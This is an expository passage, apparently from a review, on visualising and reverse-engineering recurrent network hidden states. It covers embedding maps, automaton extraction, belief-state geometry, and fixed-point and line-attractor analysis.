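*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review of the field, notes that practitioners lack clear guidance on using these methods. A common improvement is to start t-SNE from the first two principal components instead of random positions. The large-scale layout then usually stays closer to that of the principal components, and repeated runs produce more similar maps. This similarity comes partly from the shared starting point, so a few random starts are still worth trying.

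A neighbour-preservation score is the share of each state's k nearest neighbours that are still among its k nearest on the map. Random placement would give about k/(n − 1). Trustworthiness also takes into account how wrong the false neighbours are:

T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_j (r_ij − k)

For each state i, the inner sum includes only the points j that are among i's k nearest neighbours on the map but not in the state space, and r_ij is j's rank among i's neighbours in the state space. For example, a map of the toy words might pair "boy" with "chase" and "girl" with "see". In the state space, "boy" and "chase" are each other's third-nearest neighbours, and "girl" and "see" are each other's second-nearest, so with k = 1 the penalties add up to 6 and T is 0.25. A map that pairs "boy" with "girl" and "chase" with "see" scores 1.

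These scores average over the whole map, so a map with a good score can still have badly distorted regions. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* proposes a way to flag dubious embeddings and to choose settings for t-SNE and UMAP. Whatever the score, patterns in the map should finally be checked in the state space. If a map shows two groups, one can compute their silhouette from the hidden states. If it shows one group inside another, one can compare their distances from a common centre in that space.

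### Cutting a trajectory into islands

Recurrent states have a difficulty that separate cells do not. When the inputs change slowly, or when gates carry over most of the old state, each hidden state is close to the one before it. Its nearest neighbours are then mostly the states a few steps earlier and later. (Elman's word network is different, because each word moves the state to another region.)

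In a random walk, squared distances grow in proportion to the number of steps. When t-SNE maps such a walk at a perplexity of 30, about 97 per cent of a state's neighbour probability falls on states within 20 steps. In a recording of 1,000 steps, the loss therefore contains almost no information about how step 100 relates to step 600, and their positions on the map depend heavily on the initial layout. The links between successive states should hold the path together, but the layout can settle with some of those links broken, as it did for the trefoil knot. Chari and Pachter found the same kind of break at some settings of UMAP, which split a Swiss roll into islands even though the roll is a continuous sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

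One can find such cuts by drawing a line between each pair of successive states on the map. Where a line crosses a gap, the length of that step in the state space shows whether the network jumped. If the step is not unusually long, the map created the gap.

Quality scores based on nearest neighbours also need to exclude states that are close in time. When the hidden state changes slowly, a state's ten nearest neighbours may be the five states before it and the five after it. A map can preserve all ten and still fail to show that the network later returned to the same region. Excluding neighbours within, say, 20 time steps makes the score depend on whether the map shows such returns.

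### An LSTM that predicts stress in metal

Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues (2027), in *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks*, applied both PCA and t-SNE to a network that predicts how a metal plate with a hole responds to changing loads. At each step, a two-layer LSTM receives three numbers for the plate's average strain (its deformation) and predicts three for its average stress. Once the metal has deformed permanently, its stress also depends on earlier loading, so the network needs a memory. The simulated loading paths had four segments of 25 steps each, with random end points. On 3,000 test paths, the total error was 1.65 per cent of the total stress.

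The hidden state of the second layer has 64 dimensions. Two principal components explained about 88 per cent of the variance, three explained more than 93 per cent, and four reached 95 per cent. Guevara Garban and his co-authors take this as a sign that the states have a low-dimensional structure related to the main variables of the material. That is plausible, but the network has only three inputs, and its outputs depend on only three weighted sums of the hidden activations. Running the same inputs through an untrained network would show how much of the concentration of variance came from learning.

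The two plotted components hold 88 per cent of the variance, so the plot also keeps 88 per cent of the average squared distance between states. t-SNE therefore had much less lost structure to recover than it would have with nearly equidistant states. It could still reveal neighbours that differ mainly along the remaining components, the kind of finer structure the researchers hoped to see.

For the first pair of plots, they averaged the states over all the test paths at each time step. Like Elman's word averages, these points keep mainly what the paths have in common, including the changes of direction after steps 25, 50 and 75. The PCA plot showed four clusters, one for each segment. This suggests that the network responds to the changes of direction, but it doesn't show how the network stores the history of a particular path. On the t-SNE map, early steps formed a compact group and later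 ones spread out, which they connect with accumulating permanent deformation. But t-SNE evens out differences in density, so the spread has to be measured in the 64-dimensional space before it can support that interpretation.

The second pair of plots followed a single path with eight segments and 201 steps, about twice the length of the training paths. The network's cumulative error was about 3 per cent. PCA showed the eight segments as arcs, and t-SNE showed them as well-defined clusters. The segments were already known, and t-SNE mostly added separation between them.

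Some of that separation may be real. On the PCA plot, the first one to four states after each turn were away from the arcs, which suggests that the network's state moved quickly there. Measuring the step lengths in all 64 dimensions would show whether it did. If the steps at the turns are several times longer than those within a segment, the clusters reflect real jumps, but if they are about the same length, t-SNE has cut one continuous path into eight pieces.

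## Reading automata and beliefs from hidden states

The methods so far start with a trained network's hidden states and look for a pattern in them. One can also work out in advance which histories should have similar hidden states. A network can predict well without distinguishing two histories if each continuation has the same probability after both. Such histories are predictively equivalent, and an ideal map would put them at the same point.

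### Histories with the same future

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states. Each symbol it reads moves it from one state to another, and it accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular. Histories are predictively equivalent if they have the same possible continuations, and for a regular language, each group of equivalent histories corresponds to one state of the minimal automaton, the smallest that recognises the language.

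Two prefixes that allow the same next symbols are not necessarily equivalent. In the Reber grammar, both T and TX can continue with S or X. But TXS is a complete string and TS is not, so T and TX lead to different nodes. A network can give the same output after both, but it needs different hidden states to predict later symbols correctly.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, print the activations of a network with three hidden units:

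| Letters so far | Hidden state | Possible next letters |
|---|---|---|
| T | (0.84, 0.00, 0.28) | S or X |
| TX | (0.74, 0.00, 0.93) | S or X |
| TXX | (0.06, 0.09, 0.99) | T or V |

With these values, T and TX are 0.66 apart, almost as far as TX and TXX (0.69). The network separated T from TX even though the current prediction did not require it. Some other three-unit networks gave T and TX nearly the same state, so they could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second.

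Equivalence determines which histories should coincide, but not how far apart the others should be. An automaton has no distances between its states, so we can't use it to explain why one pair of clusters is closer together than another.

### Clusters that match the grammar

In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989), Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland trained an SRN with three hidden units to predict the next letter in 60,000 random Reber strings. (The 1991 paper also gives 60,000 in its text, but its captions give 200,000.) They counted a letter as predicted if its output unit's activation was above 0.3. By this criterion, the network accepted every one of 20,000 grammatical strings. Of 70,000 random strings, it accepted only the 0.3 per cent that were grammatical.

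Most of the random strings were easy to reject. A program drew each symbol from the five letters and an end marker, and only two of these six were legal at each of the first two positions, so about 89 per cent of the strings broke the grammar within two symbols. The network also passed a harder test, in which it read grammatical strings of more than 100 letters and predicted every legal next letter, and no others, at each step.

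The tree grouped hidden states by grammar node, but within each branch the states also differed by the path to the node. Strings ending in VV, PS and SXS all reach the final node, after which nothing can follow, yet their hidden states formed separate groups. An automaton in its final state has no record of how it got there. Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors called these networks graded state machines because each hidden state approximates a node but keeps traces of the path.

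The larger network, with 15 hidden units, kept more of these traces, and only two nodes had a single cluster. Cleeremans and colleagues concluded that the clusters match the nodes only when hidden units are scarce. Two separate clusters can still be equivalent if the difference between them affects neither the readout nor any later update.

Networks can also merge histories that they should keep apart. Cleeremans and his co-authors designed a second grammar in which the first letter determined the last, with a stretch in between that was the same in both cases. After training on 2.4 million letters, a 15-unit network gave both possible last letters about the same activation, whatever the first letter had been. The first letter did not help the network predict the letters in between.

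They then made the probabilities in the middle stretch depend slightly on the first letter. After the same amount of training, they tested the network on strings with the original, equal probabilities, so the middle letters gave no hint about the first one. The network predicted the last letter correctly in 66.9 per cent of strings and wrongly in 11.3 per cent, and it favoured neither letter in the rest. Accuracy was high when the middle stretch was short and fell to chance when it reached seven letters. A map can therefore lack a distinction that an ideal predictor would need, particularly one that matters only much later.

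### Extracting an automaton

If regions of the state space behave like the states of an automaton, it should be possible to write that automaton down. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for networks that accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. The networks were second-order, which means that each input symbol has its own recurrent weights. The extraction has five steps:

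1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal parts. With N units, this cuts the state space into q^N boxes.
2. Start from the network's initial state, and make its box the start state of the automaton.
3. Feed in each possible symbol and record which box the new hidden state falls into. A new box becomes a new automaton state, and a familiar box gets an arrow leading back to it.
4. Repeat step 3 from each new state until no new boxes appear. Mark a state as accepting if the network accepts there.
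5. Minimise the automaton by merging states that give the same answers for all possible continuations.

The single-unit network from the discussion of contraction, h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + 0.5 x_t, is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose that it starts at 0 and accepts a string if the final state is at least 0.75. It then accepts exactly the strings that end in 11. If the first hidden state found in each box represents the whole box, the extraction gives:

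| q | States found | States after minimising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | rejects every string |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | wrongly accepts 1101 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | correct |

With two boxes, the first state found in the upper box is 0.5, where the network rejects, so the whole box counts as rejecting. With three boxes, the states after 1 and after 110 share the middle box, so the automaton treats 1101 like 11. It has the right number of states but recognises the wrong language. With four boxes, one boundary falls exactly at 0.75.

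Giles and his co-authors tested their method on a randomly generated ten-state grammar that they had not looked at beforehand. They trained two networks with six hidden units and two with ten on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, and three of the four learned the training strings. They extracted the same ten-state automaton from one of the ten-unit networks at q = 2 and from the successful six-unit network at q = 2, 3 and 4. All other settings gave different automata, most with more than 100 states. They chose the ten-state automaton because it was small and kept recurring, and it turned out to be correct.

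The networks misclassified a small number of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1 per cent. The extracted automaton made no errors. This is a good result if the aim is to find the grammar, but the automaton misdescribes the network on every string that the network misclassifies.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute such errors on long strings to the instability of the network's internal states. A hidden state can drift a little with each symbol until it behaves like a different automaton state. Extraction removes this drift because it continues from one representative hidden state for each box. Leaving out this part of the network's behavior can make the automaton perform better than the network.

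### Kolen's objection to extraction

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen criticised several studies that extracted automata, including a similar one by Watrous and Kuhn (1991). He started from the standard definition in automata theory, under which two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Two hidden states can fall in the same box without meeting this condition.

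His first example was a three-unit network with no input, whose output was A when the first unit was negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, some points gave A and others B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region in which the network's state moves. Smaller boxes would only delay this. The extracted machine's transitions then appear random, although the network is deterministic.

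Kolen also considered a point that moves around a circle at constant speed, while an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs such as rrrlll, where the lengths of neighbouring runs differ by at most one. The records of points moving at different speeds form a language in which these runs can have any length. No finite automaton can recognise this language, but a context-free grammar can describe it because it can match two counts. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the language has three matching runs and needs a more powerful, context-sensitive grammar. The point moves the same way in both cases, so he concluded that the type of machine depends on the observer.

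The circle example is less damaging for a network that accepts or rejects strings. The readout determines the outputs, so changing the boxes doesn't change the language the network recognises. A poor choice of boxes can still produce the wrong automaton, as it did in the toy example. Kolen's first example is harder to answer, because there may be no finite automaton to find when nearby states keep separating. A contraction avoids this problem only because it gradually loses the differences between earlier inputs.

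### Queries and counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, instead of choosing the partition in advance. L* learns an automaton by asking a teacher, here the trained network, whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

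L* tests predictive equivalence directly. It keeps a table of histories and possible continuations, and it treats two histories as the same state if their rows match. For the toy network, L* might begin with no continuations, so it compares only the answers for the strings themselves. The empty string, 0 and 1 are all rejected, which suggests an automaton that rejects everything. The counterexample 11 then leads it to add the continuation 1:

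| History | With nothing added | With 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | reject | reject |
| 0 | reject | reject |
| 1 | reject | accept |
| 11 | accept | accept |

There are now three different rows, which are the three states of the correct automaton.

To find counterexamples, Weiss and her co-authors build a second automaton from the hidden states, starting with the whole state space as one region. They follow strings through both automata until the two conflict, then check the relevant strings on the network. If the network contradicts the L* automaton, they have a counterexample. If it contradicts the second automaton, they split a region to separate hidden states that behave differently. The first split creates many regions at once, and each later split adds one.

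This answers the complaint about arbitrary boxes well, because the final automaton has separate states only where the network classifies some strings differently. It still doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network, since both automata can share an error. The method also gives limited information about the similarity space, because L* uses only the network's answers, and the hidden states serve only to find counterexamples. Two histories in the same automaton state may therefore be far apart in the state space.

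The method worked well on simple languages. For the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages of 0s and 1s, it recovered the correct automaton from GRUs with 100 hidden units per layer in under two seconds each. Weiss and her co-authors also trained nine GRUs on random ten-state automata with three symbols. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8 per cent of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, but one had 155, so a network that recognises a simple language almost perfectly can still be more complex than the language requires.

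Fixed boxes were impractical for networks of this size. With 50 hidden units, splitting each unit's range into only two parts gives 2^50 boxes, about a million billion. After 1,000 seconds, the extraction was still incomplete and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

Balanced parentheses are harder because they can be nested to any depth, which no finite automaton can handle. The extracted automata handled them only up to a limited depth, and each counterexample usually raised the limit by one. With the new method, they reached a depth of 8 for both a GRU and an LSTM, compared with 2 and 3 when the counterexamples came from random strings. Wiles, Blair and Bodén argue in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn such languages through the way their activations move, and can generalise beyond what a finite automaton allows. A finite automaton extracted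 from such a network would miss this ability.

Counterexamples also revealed errors that ordinary testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was correct on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, but it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L* ran out of time on this network after proposing a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no such errors.

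Later work tried other ways to build the automaton. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, merged states instead of splitting regions. They extracted faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages and found that more data improved the results. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, extracted finite-state machines from a network that predicted language, without using its weights or architecture.

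### From automata to beliefs

When a sequence is partly random, two histories can allow the same continuations but give them different probabilities. Such sequences are commonly modeled with a hidden Markov model (HMM), which moves at random between a few hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. (These hidden states belong to the process, not to the network.) An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities form the belief state.

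Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update after a symbol x as

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and entry (i, j) of T^(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the new values, so dividing by that total makes them sum to 1.

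Suppose that a process has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits 0 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and otherwise emits 1. Before any symbols, both states have a probability of 0.5. If the first symbol is 0, the probability that A produced it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. The process may then change state, so the probability of A for the next symbol is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Repeating the calculation gives:

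| Symbols so far | Probability of A | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 00 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 01 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 11 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The histories 01 and 10 contain the same symbols, but they lead to different beliefs because the latest symbol is stronger evidence about the current state. With each further 0, the probability of A rises towards 0.87 without ever reaching it. The process therefore has infinitely many belief states, and no finite automaton can track them exactly.

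Belief states, unlike automaton states, also have a natural notion of distance. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the belief-state geometry as the set of points plotted from the beliefs after every possible sequence. For two hidden states the points lie on a line, and for three they lie in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that contexts with nearby belief vectors must lead to similar predictions about the future.

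A short calculation shows this for the two-state example. If a future event has probability a when the process is in A and b when it is in B, its probability under a belief p is pa + (1 − p)b. For two beliefs p and p′, the difference is (p − p′)(a − b), which is never larger than the difference between the beliefs. The probability of any future event after 01 therefore differs by at most 0.14 from its probability after 10. A map of a good predictor might show a continuous range of states here, and an algorithm that cut the range into clusters would create boundaries that the process does not have.

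### Finding belief states in trained networks

Shai and his co-authors looked for this geometry in transformers that had learned to predict symbols from small HMMs. They recorded the activations in the residual stream, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer, and used linear regression to estimate the beliefs from them:

b ≈ W a + c

Here a is a vector of activations, b is the correct belief state, and the regression chooses W and c to minimise the squared error. Unlike PCA, this method tests for a structure that the researcher has calculated in advance.

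Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional activations of the last layer in which the points formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put all the points near the centre of the triangle, so it could not produce the fractal from just any labels.

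In Mess3, however, the distances between beliefs closely match the distances between next-symbol predictions. The same is true of the two-state example, where the probability of a 0 is 0.2 + 0.6p. A network could therefore show the right geometry by representing only its next-symbol prediction.

Their second process separates these possibilities. It produces the same kind of sequence as Elman's stream of bits, in which the first two of every three bits determine the third. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the network needs the first bit to predict the third. An observer who doesn't know where the groups of three begin can have 36 different belief states. The regression recovered them from the activations of all the transformer's layers together, but not from any single layer. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched those between the true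 beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions.

These values measure distances after the regression, which had already fitted the activations to the true beliefs. They don't show that histories with similar beliefs are close together in the full activation space, because large differences along other directions could separate them. There are also only 36 beliefs. If the activations for each belief formed a tight group, a linear map from 35 or more dimensions could usually send the 36 groups to any 36 points. A good fit might then show only that the network groups histories by belief, not that it arranges the groups correctly. Repeating the regression with the positions shuffled among the 36 beliefs would test this.

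The theory applies more directly to recurrent networks than to transformers, because a recurrent network has access to the past only through its hidden state, while a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. To predict as well as possible at every later step, a recurrent network must keep in that state everything about the past that matters for the future. Shai and his co-authors cite a 2024 project in which Keenan Pepper found that recurrent networks represent the belief-state geometry of the processes Shai's group had tested.

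A network must contain this information to predict perfectly, but it doesn't have to arrange it linearly. Shai and his co-authors mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear arrangement in trained transformers is therefore an empirical finding about training and does not follow from the theory. Shai and his co-authors also did not test whether the networks use this arrangement to update their beliefs.

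All their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, the belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could only represent it in compressed form. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the search to large language models that read a sequence from an HMM in their context, but looks for only part of the full geometry because the context is finite.

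### Recurrent networks that imitate hidden Markov models

A network can also generate the output of an HMM instead of predicting it. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as an HMM's. Without the noise, every trained network settled at a single fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, so the HMM's hidden states did not each have a separate stable state in the network.

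With noise, the hidden state moved around closed loops. For an HMM with two states, the loop had two regions where the network stayed for a while, each favouring a different output, and the network moved quickly between them. Silencing a few units that start these transitions kept the network in one region. Clustering the hidden states would probably find the two regions and suggest a two-state machine, but it would not show that the regions depend on noise or that the network returns to a single fixed point when the noise stops.

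When Torre and his co-authors increased the number of states in a chain-shaped HMM from two to five, the network did not develop more slow regions. It produced the intermediate output probabilities by aligning its readout with the loop. This shows that a network can reproduce the statistics of an HMM without having a cluster for each state, but the five-state chain was a poor test for such clusters. By the formula for its transition probabilities, the three middle states last only about 1.06 steps on average, so matching the HMM hardly requires slow regions for them. The three-state chain is more informative because its middle state lasts about 2.2 steps, though this is still short compared with the 20 steps of each state in the two-state chain.

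The absence of a cluster for each state is also compatible with the results on belief states. A network that predicts must infer the hidden state of an outside process from the symbols it receives, whereas Torre's networks received only noise and had no outside process to infer. Many different HMMs can also generate the same sequences, so a network can match the output of a five-state HMM without having those five states.

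## Fixed points and the forces that move the state

Two hidden states can be almost identical and still lead to opposite behaviour. A single hidden unit with no input is enough to show this. Suppose that its update is

h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1})

where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The distances between two pairs of starting states then change as follows:

| Steps | Distance between 0.01 and −0.01 | Distance between 0.3 and 0.9 |
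|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 1.91 | less than 0.000001 |

A map of the starting states would show the first pair close together and the second pair far apart, but they end up the other way around. Predicting the outcome requires studying the update as well as the distances.

### Attractors, repellers and saddles

The unit stays where it is if h = tanh(2h). This equation has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.9575, which are the unit's fixed points. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small distance from it by the slope of the update there, 2(1 − h²). At 0 the slope is 2, so the distance doubles and 0 is a repeller. At the other two points the slope is about 0.17, so each step removes about five sixths of the distance and the points are attractors. Every positive state converges to 0.9575 and every negative state to −0.9575, so 0.01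 and −0.01 end up about 1.915 apart, while 0.3 and 0.9 end up together.

A contraction brings any two different states closer together at each step. Fixed points do not move, so a contraction can have only one for each constant input. A network that keeps one of several memories indefinitely must therefore stretch some distances.

With many units, a matrix J, called the Jacobian, takes the place of the slope. Its entry J_ij = ∂F_i/∂h_j is the rate at which the next activation of unit i changes with the current activation of unit j. If a state is a small step δ away from a fixed point, the update turns that step into approximately Jδ. Replacing the update with this matrix is called linearisation.

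The eigenvalues of J describe how the state's difference from the fixed point changes along each eigenvector. The difference shrinks at every step if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A negative eigenvalue also moves the state to the opposite side of the fixed point at each step, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate around it.

Suppose the toy network has a second unit that halves its activation at every step. The point (0, 0) then has eigenvalues of 2 and 0.5. States approach it along the second axis and leave along the first, which makes it a saddle. States from a large region can approach a saddle and then move to one of two attractors, depending on which side they leave from.

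*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) justifies linearisation with the Hartman-Grobman theorem. By this theorem, a network close to a hyperbolic fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearisation. When the network updates in discrete steps, a fixed point is hyperbolic if its linearisation has no eigenvalue of magnitude 1. But a network needs an eigenvalue of 1 to hold a continuous quantity, such as a running total, without loss, so the theorem doesn't cover an ideal memory of this kind.

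### Searching for the points

Running a network until it stops will find an attractor, and running it backwards will find a repeller. Neither method finds a saddle, because the state can leave a saddle in both directions of time. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for places where the state barely moves. For a network that updates in steps, their method works like this:

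1. Run the network on its task and save some of its hidden states as starting points.
2. Freeze the weights, hold the input at a constant value x*, and adjust each saved state to reduce q(h) = ½‖F(h, x*) − h‖².
3. Keep the states where q is close to zero.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each of them and find its eigenvalues.

The quantity q is half the squared speed of the state, and it is zero only at a fixed point. In the toy unit, the speed between 0 and 0.9575 is highest at about 0.44. If we start at 0.1 and repeatedly make small changes that reduce q, we arrive at the repeller, 0. The network itself would move from 0.1 to 0.9575.

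The search can also stop at a slow point, where the speed is low but not zero. With a constant input of 0.55, the toy unit follows h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + 0.55) and has no negative fixed point, but near −0.71 it moves only about 0.009 per step. Starting from −0.9575, it takes 26 steps to become positive, compared with three for a constant input of 1. In a task that lasts ten steps, the slow point would work almost as well as a true memory.

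There is no general rule for how slow a slow point has to be. Sussillo and Barak require that, for the states of interest, the linear term Jδ be larger than both the remaining movement at the point and the quadratic term that linearisation leaves out. Researchers often set a threshold for q or keep a fixed number of points. For example, *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) took 1,000 random states from each of two memory periods of a task and computed eigenvalues at the 100 slowest points the search found.

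### Three bits of memory

The toy unit can store one bit because its state settles at 0.9575 if it starts above zero and at −0.9575 if it starts below. If the state is at −0.9575, an input of 2 for a single step moves it to 0.085, and from there it rises to 0.9575. An input of 1.9 moves it only to −0.015, so it returns to −0.9575.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network with 1,000 units to store three bits. Its three inputs were mostly zero but occasionally sent a pulse of 1 or −1. Each of its three outputs had to keep the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The task therefore has eight memories, which correspond to the eight states of a finite automaton.

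The search started from 600 states that the network had visited while switching between memories, and it found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction each, and when the network started just beside one of them, it moved to one of two memories.

If the eight memories are the corners of a cube, switching one bit moves the state along an edge. A cube has only 12 edges, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. The redundant saddles are not surprising, because nobody designed this arrangement. In the same task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a network with eight attractors, whose saddles had one, two or three unstable directions.

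To test what the saddles do, Sussillo and Barak varied the size of the pulse from 0 to 1 for one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle, until it crossed to the other memory. This is good evidence that the saddle lies on the border between the two memories, although the test covers only one of the 24 possible transitions.

Clustering the states between pulses would probably also have found eight groups, but it would not have found the borders between them, because states on either side of a saddle can be arbitrarily close together.

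### Cycles and slow surfaces

A fixed point can shape a network's behaviour even if the state never comes near it. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, with a constant input specifying which one. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state followed. (The four slowest waves had a second fixed point outside the loop.) Each central point had two unstable directions, in which the linearised network spiralled outwards at a frequency that closely matched the required one.

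Each of these fixed points existed only under the constant input that specified the corresponding frequency. The linearisation remained useful at a distance from the fixed point, because the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term on all 51 loops.

Another of their networks, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses it received, so it had to store two continuous numbers. The search found only two fixed points, but many slow points that together formed a two-dimensional surface. At each slow point, the state of the linearised network barely moved in two directions and quickly returned to the surface from all the others. A trial lasted about 30 seconds of simulated time, while drift along the surface became visible in simulations of 1,000 seconds. If Sussillo and Barak had looked only for exact fixed points, they would have missed most of the network's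 memory.

### Networks that learned to count

Elman's *Language as a dynamical system* describes words as regions of the state space and grammar as the attractors and repellers that constrain how the state moves between them. Researchers measured these forces in a small example, counting networks.

The task was to predict the next symbol in strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, in which n a's precede n b's. A network can't know when the first b will arrive, but after that it should predict the remaining b's and then the a that starts the next string, which no finite automaton can do for every n.

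Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 recurrent networks with two hidden units each on strings with n up to 11. After a million inputs, nine networks could handle strings up to n = 7, and one reached n = 11. After two million, four generalised to n = 12 and one to n = 18. Most of the others predicted the symbol they had just read. After three million, no network could handle strings beyond n = 11, and the networks that had generalised had lost their solutions.

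The hidden activations in Wiles and Elman's network oscillated during a run of a's, although the researchers had expected one unit to act as a counter, with an activation that rose or fell steadily with every a. A run of a's is a constant input, so the network has fixed points specific to that input. The state jumped back and forth around one of them, an attractor, coming closer each time. The first b moved the state near a repeller, and further b's moved it away in growing jumps until it crossed the line at which the readout predicts an a.

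Suppose each a multiplies the distance from the attractor by −0.7. After three a's, the distance is 0.34 times its original size. If the first b puts the state at a matching distance from the repeller, and each b then multiplies that distance by −1/0.7, three b's restore the original distance. The same holds for any number of a's followed by an equal number of b's, as long as the two factors multiply to 1.

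*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) compares these factors in four networks with two hidden units. The table shows the largest eigenvalue for each input:

| Highest n | Eigenvalue for a | Eigenvalue for b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

Only the two networks that generalised have products close to 1. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, and a matching product is not enough, because the first b also has to carry the distance over correctly. But comparing the products explains the difference between the networks better than a map would. The network that reached n = 8 even looked more like an ordinary counter, since it handled most of the a's along one hidden unit and most of the b's along the other.

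Wiles and Elman say that one cannot read the current count from the state. In the linear approximation it is possible in principle, because each a shrinks the distance from the attractor by a known factor, but the distances soon become tiny. With the eigenvalue of −0.637, the states after 24 and 25 a's are on opposite sides of the attractor but only about 0.00003 of the original distance apart. On almost any map they would appear as the same point, although one requires 24 b's and the other 25.

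Such a network is therefore sensitive to noise. If each step multiplies the distance by 0.7 and the noise is a thousandth of the original distance, the signal shrinks to the size of the noise after about 19 a's. Wiles and colleagues point out that errors should increase gradually with the length of the string. An automaton with a limited stack would instead work perfectly up to its limit and then fail.

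In *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) showed that an SRN can process this language by counting up and down. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extends their result to tasks in which the network must also copy and store its counts. Blair and a colleague later found both damped oscillation and spirals around fixed points on similar prediction tasks, so oscillation is not the only possible mechanism.

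### Adding up the sentiment of a review

The counting networks had two hidden units and two symbols. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to networks that classified whole reviews as positive or negative, in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and another gated design, the update-gate network, on reviews from Yelp and IMDB and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

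In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three principal components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. The states of an untrained LSTM given the same reviews spread over many more dimensions, so training had produced the concentration. In plots, the state moved towards one end of a line after words such as "great" and towards the other end after words such as "horrible".

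To find out what kept the state in place between such words, they set the input to zero and searched for fixed points. They found about 500 points with a mean squared step per unit below 10⁻⁸. The points lay along a curve that ran in nearly the same direction as the readout weights. This arrangement is called a line attractor. The state returns to the line when something pushes it off, but stays where it is along the line. Its position along the line can therefore store a running total.

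The eigenvalues show how long the total lasts. An eigenvalue λ has a time constant of

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

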